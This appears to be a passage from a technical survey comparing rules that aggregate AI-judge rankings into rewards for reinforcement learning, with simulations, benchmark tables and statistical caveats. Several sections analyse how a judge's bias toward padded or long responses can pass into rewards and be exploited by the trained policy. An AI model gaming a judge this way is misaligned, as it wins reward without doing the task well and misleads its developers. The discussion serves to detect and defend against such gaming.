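Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two halves, and $d$ is the Kendall tau distance with an extra half point for every pair that is tied in at least one output. Without that penalty, a rule that always output a tie for every pair would appear perfectly consistent.

The method is based on the fact that the variance of an estimate is half the expected squared difference between two independent copies of it. Among unbiased estimators, the one whose copies differ least is therefore the most accurate.

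Berker and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known true order. Each of 100 voters ranked 10 of 100 items, with the rankings generated by either a Mallows or a Plackett–Luce model. Rules that agreed better across halves also came closer to the true order. Kemeny did best on both measures for the Mallows data, and the Plackett–Luce fit did best on both for the Plackett–Luce data. The method therefore picked the best rule in each case without using any information about which model had generated the rankings.

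On real data, the best rule varied. Reviewers of proposals for the ALMA radio telescope each ranked ten proposals. On their rankings, Borda and Plackett–Luce were about equally consistent, and Kemeny was clearly worse, although the program had only 15 minutes per split to search for each Kemeny ranking. Dropping each proposal's best and worst rank before computing Borda scores made the results less consistent. In 21 of 25 US city elections, at least one rule gave identical results on both halves in every split, but not always the same rule.

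The method can also compare ways of combining absolute scores. For 119 telescope proposals with six to eight scores each, the normalized distance between halves was 0.364 for the arithmetic mean, 0.371 for the median, 0.409 for the highest score and 0.444 for the lowest.

### What the method guarantees

Berker and colleagues also proved that the method has several desirable properties. If every voter reverses their ranking, the method switches to the mirror image of the positional rule it would have chosen, such as from plurality to veto. Given enough rankings, it picks plurality when only the first places carry information and the lower places are thoroughly shuffled. It does so because any rule that gives weight to differences among the shuffled places tends to find opposite patterns in the two halves.

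The method also has two defects. A rule that is best for each of two batches of rankings may not be best for the combined data. And a response's final position can fall when some rankings move it up, because the change can make the method switch rules. Berker and colleagues proved that any method that treats all voters alike and has the properties above must have both defects. A developer can avoid the second defect during training by choosing a rule once and keeping it for the whole run.

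One response group is also too small for the method. Applying it to the nine rankings in the example, with Kemeny ties broken at random, gives these expected distances:

| Rule | Expected distance between halves, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Borda | 1.91 |
| Copeland | 1.81 |
| Kemeny | 1.68 |
| Veto | 1.51 |

Veto has the lowest distance because it ties A, B and C in every half, and each tied pair adds only half a point. The other rules do worse than ordering A, B and C at random, which would give an average distance of 1.5. For example, A and B have equal Borda counts overall, so if A leads in one half, B leads in the other. A developer should therefore average the distances over many prompts and exclude rules like veto in advance.

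Each half also contains only about half the rankings, so the test can underrate a rule that needs more data. The Kendall tau distance ignores the spacing between rewards, which GRPO depends on. But the method works with any distance measure, so a developer can compare the advantages from the two halves instead.

### How a shared bias passes the test

The argument from estimators requires an unbiased estimate. Suppose a rule's score for a response is $q+b+u_1$ in one half and $q+b+u_2$ in the other, where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b$ is a bias present in every call, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent random errors with mean zero and equal variance. Then

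$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{difference between halves})^2\right] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(\text{error})^2\right] = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The bias cancels out of the first expression but not the second. Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all items and all voters alike. This prevents the rule itself from favoring a particular response, but it doesn't correct for a judge that favors one.

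The test can even choose the rule that passes on more of the bias. Suppose a judge ranks a padded response, a better, concise one and a poor one. In 60% of calls the padding works, and the judge ranks them padded, concise, poor. In the other 40% it detects the padding and ranks them concise, poor, padded. With enough rankings, plurality puts the padded response first because it has the most first places. Borda puts the concise response first, with an average of 1.4 points to the padded response's 1.2.

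The expected distance between the results from two independent batches of 45 rankings is about 0.16 under plurality and 0.30 under Borda. Almost all of that distance comes from differences in how the padded and concise responses are ordered. Aggregation by Consistency would choose plurality because its distance is smaller, and would therefore reward the padding.

Splitting the rankings by source instead of at random gives a harder test. A developer can put one judge's rankings in the first half and another's in the second, or do the same with two wordings of the prompt. Agreement between the halves then can't come from a quirk of one judge or wording, but the test won't detect biases that both share.

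### Held-out likelihood

For rules that have a noise model, a developer can also fit the model to some of the rankings and calculate the probability it assigns to the rest. The model that assigns the highest probability to these held-out rankings describes the judge best. The developer should hold out whole rankings instead of single pairs, because the pairs within a ranking are not independent. Sana and colleagues used this check on their Mallows model.

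The example shows why a model must be tested on rankings it wasn't fitted to. A Mallows model fitted to all nine rankings of A, B and C gives them a geometric mean probability of 18%, slightly better than the 17% from guessing among the six orders. If we leave out one ranking at a time, fit the model to the other eight and predict the missing one, the mean falls to 14%, worse than guessing. Like the consistency test, this comparison needs many prompts to be useful.

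Held-out likelihood tests the whole distribution of rankings, so it can detect a model that gets the order right but the gaps between responses wrong. It can't compare rules that have no noise model, such as Copeland, but Aggregation by Consistency can. Berker and colleagues add that the usual noise models assume a single true order.

This check also fails to detect a bias that appears in both the fitting data and the held-out rankings. If the judge ranks padded responses first in both, a model that predicts this scores well.

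### Comparing rules with trusted labels

Trusted labels can expose a shared bias, such as a preference for longer or more assertive responses, so they should include pairs in which the worse response has those traits. When comparing two rules on labeled pairs, a developer should count the pairs on which they disagree, since both rules score the same on the rest. If two rules disagree on 60 of 1,000 pairs and the first is right on 36 of those, it is 1.2 percentage points more accurate overall, but a 36–24 split is only 1.5 standard deviations from even.

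Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, compared rules on rankings by AI judges. Six GPT-4o and Claude models answered the same questions, and each ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question and compared the result with the models' order on Chatbot Arena. On a set of general questions, the average correlations were:

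| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Direct maximization of Kendall correlation | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| Best single judge | 0.313 | 0.291 |

(Dodgson's rule counts the swaps of neighbors needed to make each response a Condorcet winner.)

Kemeny came first on one measure and second on the other, but its lead is small. The first two methods in the table are equivalent when all rankings are complete, yet their results differ by 0.022 and 0.012 on the two measures. Borda and average rank are equivalent too, but differ by 0.026 on the second measure. Implementation details, perhaps the handling of ties, therefore mattered about as much as the choice between Kemeny and Copeland. On a set of Chinese exam questions, the best single judge had a higher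 average Pearson correlation than Kemeny, 0.376 to 0.365. The reference is imperfect, because a model that people prefer overall does not write the best answer to every question.

Aggregation rules can be tested on math problems, which have objective answers. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) had a judge compare solutions by many models and used several rules to choose a final answer. Across the paper's 12 main settings, accuracy averaged 80.7% for Elo, 85.0% for Copeland and 86.2% for Bradley–Terry. Elo adjusts the ratings after each comparison, so its result can depend on the order in which it processes the comparisons.

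All three rules did worse than taking the most common answer, which was right 94.8% of the time. A method that combined Borda-style scores from the same comparisons with the judge's separate scores for each solution reached 96.9%. The comparisons alone left out useful evidence, and none of the three rules made up for that.

The number of candidates also mattered. With solutions from the three weakest models, Copeland, Bradley–Terry and the combined method all chose the right answer about 27% of the time. With the 30 weakest, Copeland reached 64%, Bradley–Terry 61% and the combined method 92%. Rules that give similar results on groups of four may therefore give different results on groups of 64.

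The measure of accuracy also affects how large the differences between methods look. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares ways of combining scores on separate criteria, first against labeled rankings and then in GRPO training. In one test with a Qwen3.6 model, the share of groups ranked in exactly the right order rose from 17% with binary scores to 42% with the paper's own method, while the share of correctly ordered pairs rose only from 89% to 94%.

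### The training comparison by Liu and colleagues

Good agreement with labels does not guarantee a better policy, so the last step is to train with each rule. Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and repeated each method with five random seeds. GPT-4.1 then graded the policies on Arena-Hard:

| Reward | Mean score | Standard deviation |
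|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| Absolute scores | 48.4 | 0.9 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.4 | 1.2 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 | 0.8 |
| Reversing random verdicts in cycles | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Plackett–Luce | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| Win rates | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Deleting random verdicts in cycles | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Elo | 52.0 | 1.1 |
| HodgeRank (scores from the Hodge decomposition) | 52.5 | 1.0 |
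| Topological Consensus Rewards | 52.9 | 1.1 |

Topological Consensus Rewards, which delete the verdicts that conflict with a consensus order, have the highest mean, 1.3 points above win rates (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 2.8) and 0.4 points above HodgeRank (−1.1 to 1.9). Either true difference could be zero. With this much variation between runs, a developer would need about 11 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points, and about 110 to detect one of 0.4.

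Another reason for caution is that, when the judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank scores differ only in scale from win rates that count ties as half a win. The two methods therefore give the same standardized advantages. If Liu and colleagues counted ties that way, the 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and win rates is due to chance alone. Otherwise, it reflects chance and how they handled ties.

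Topological Consensus Rewards differ from HodgeRank only in the few groups with cycles. An apparently identical setup scored 51.8 instead of 52.9 in the comparison of judge prompts described earlier. That 1.1-point difference is almost as large as the method's lead over win rates.

Rank Centrality is 3 points behind the leader (interval 1.6 to 4.4), a gap too large to attribute to chance. But the algorithm printed in the paper moves from winners to losers, the opposite of the usual direction, so it would give the highest rewards to the responses that lose most. If the experiment used that version, the result doesn't measure how well Rank Centrality works. The comparison also doesn't test a model of whole rankings, because the method labeled Plackett–Luce is a Bradley–Terry fit to pairs.

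The other benchmarks provide stronger evidence for Topological Consensus Rewards. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the model trained with them scored 8.06, compared with 7.58 for the model trained with win rates, a gap several times its standard error. The gap was similar, 7.46 to 6.89, when Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model with another algorithm. On WritingBench, however, Topological Consensus Rewards led 8.56 to 8.44 with the larger model but trailed 8.37 to 8.39 with the smaller one. The paper gives no HodgeRank results on either benchmark, so the gains may not be specific to deleting verdicts.

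Other choices may matter more than the aggregation rule. In the single runs by Yang and colleagues described earlier, two comparison schedules gave scores about 6 points apart on a different benchmark.

AI judges also graded all three benchmarks. The graders were different models from the judge that provided the rewards, so a policy could not raise its scores by exploiting quirks that only that judge had. But errors are correlated across models, and if the judge and the grader both favor long answers, a rule that passes more of that preference into the rewards will score higher. A developer running a similar comparison should have people grade a sample of the outputs without knowing which rule produced them, and should report response lengths along with the scores.
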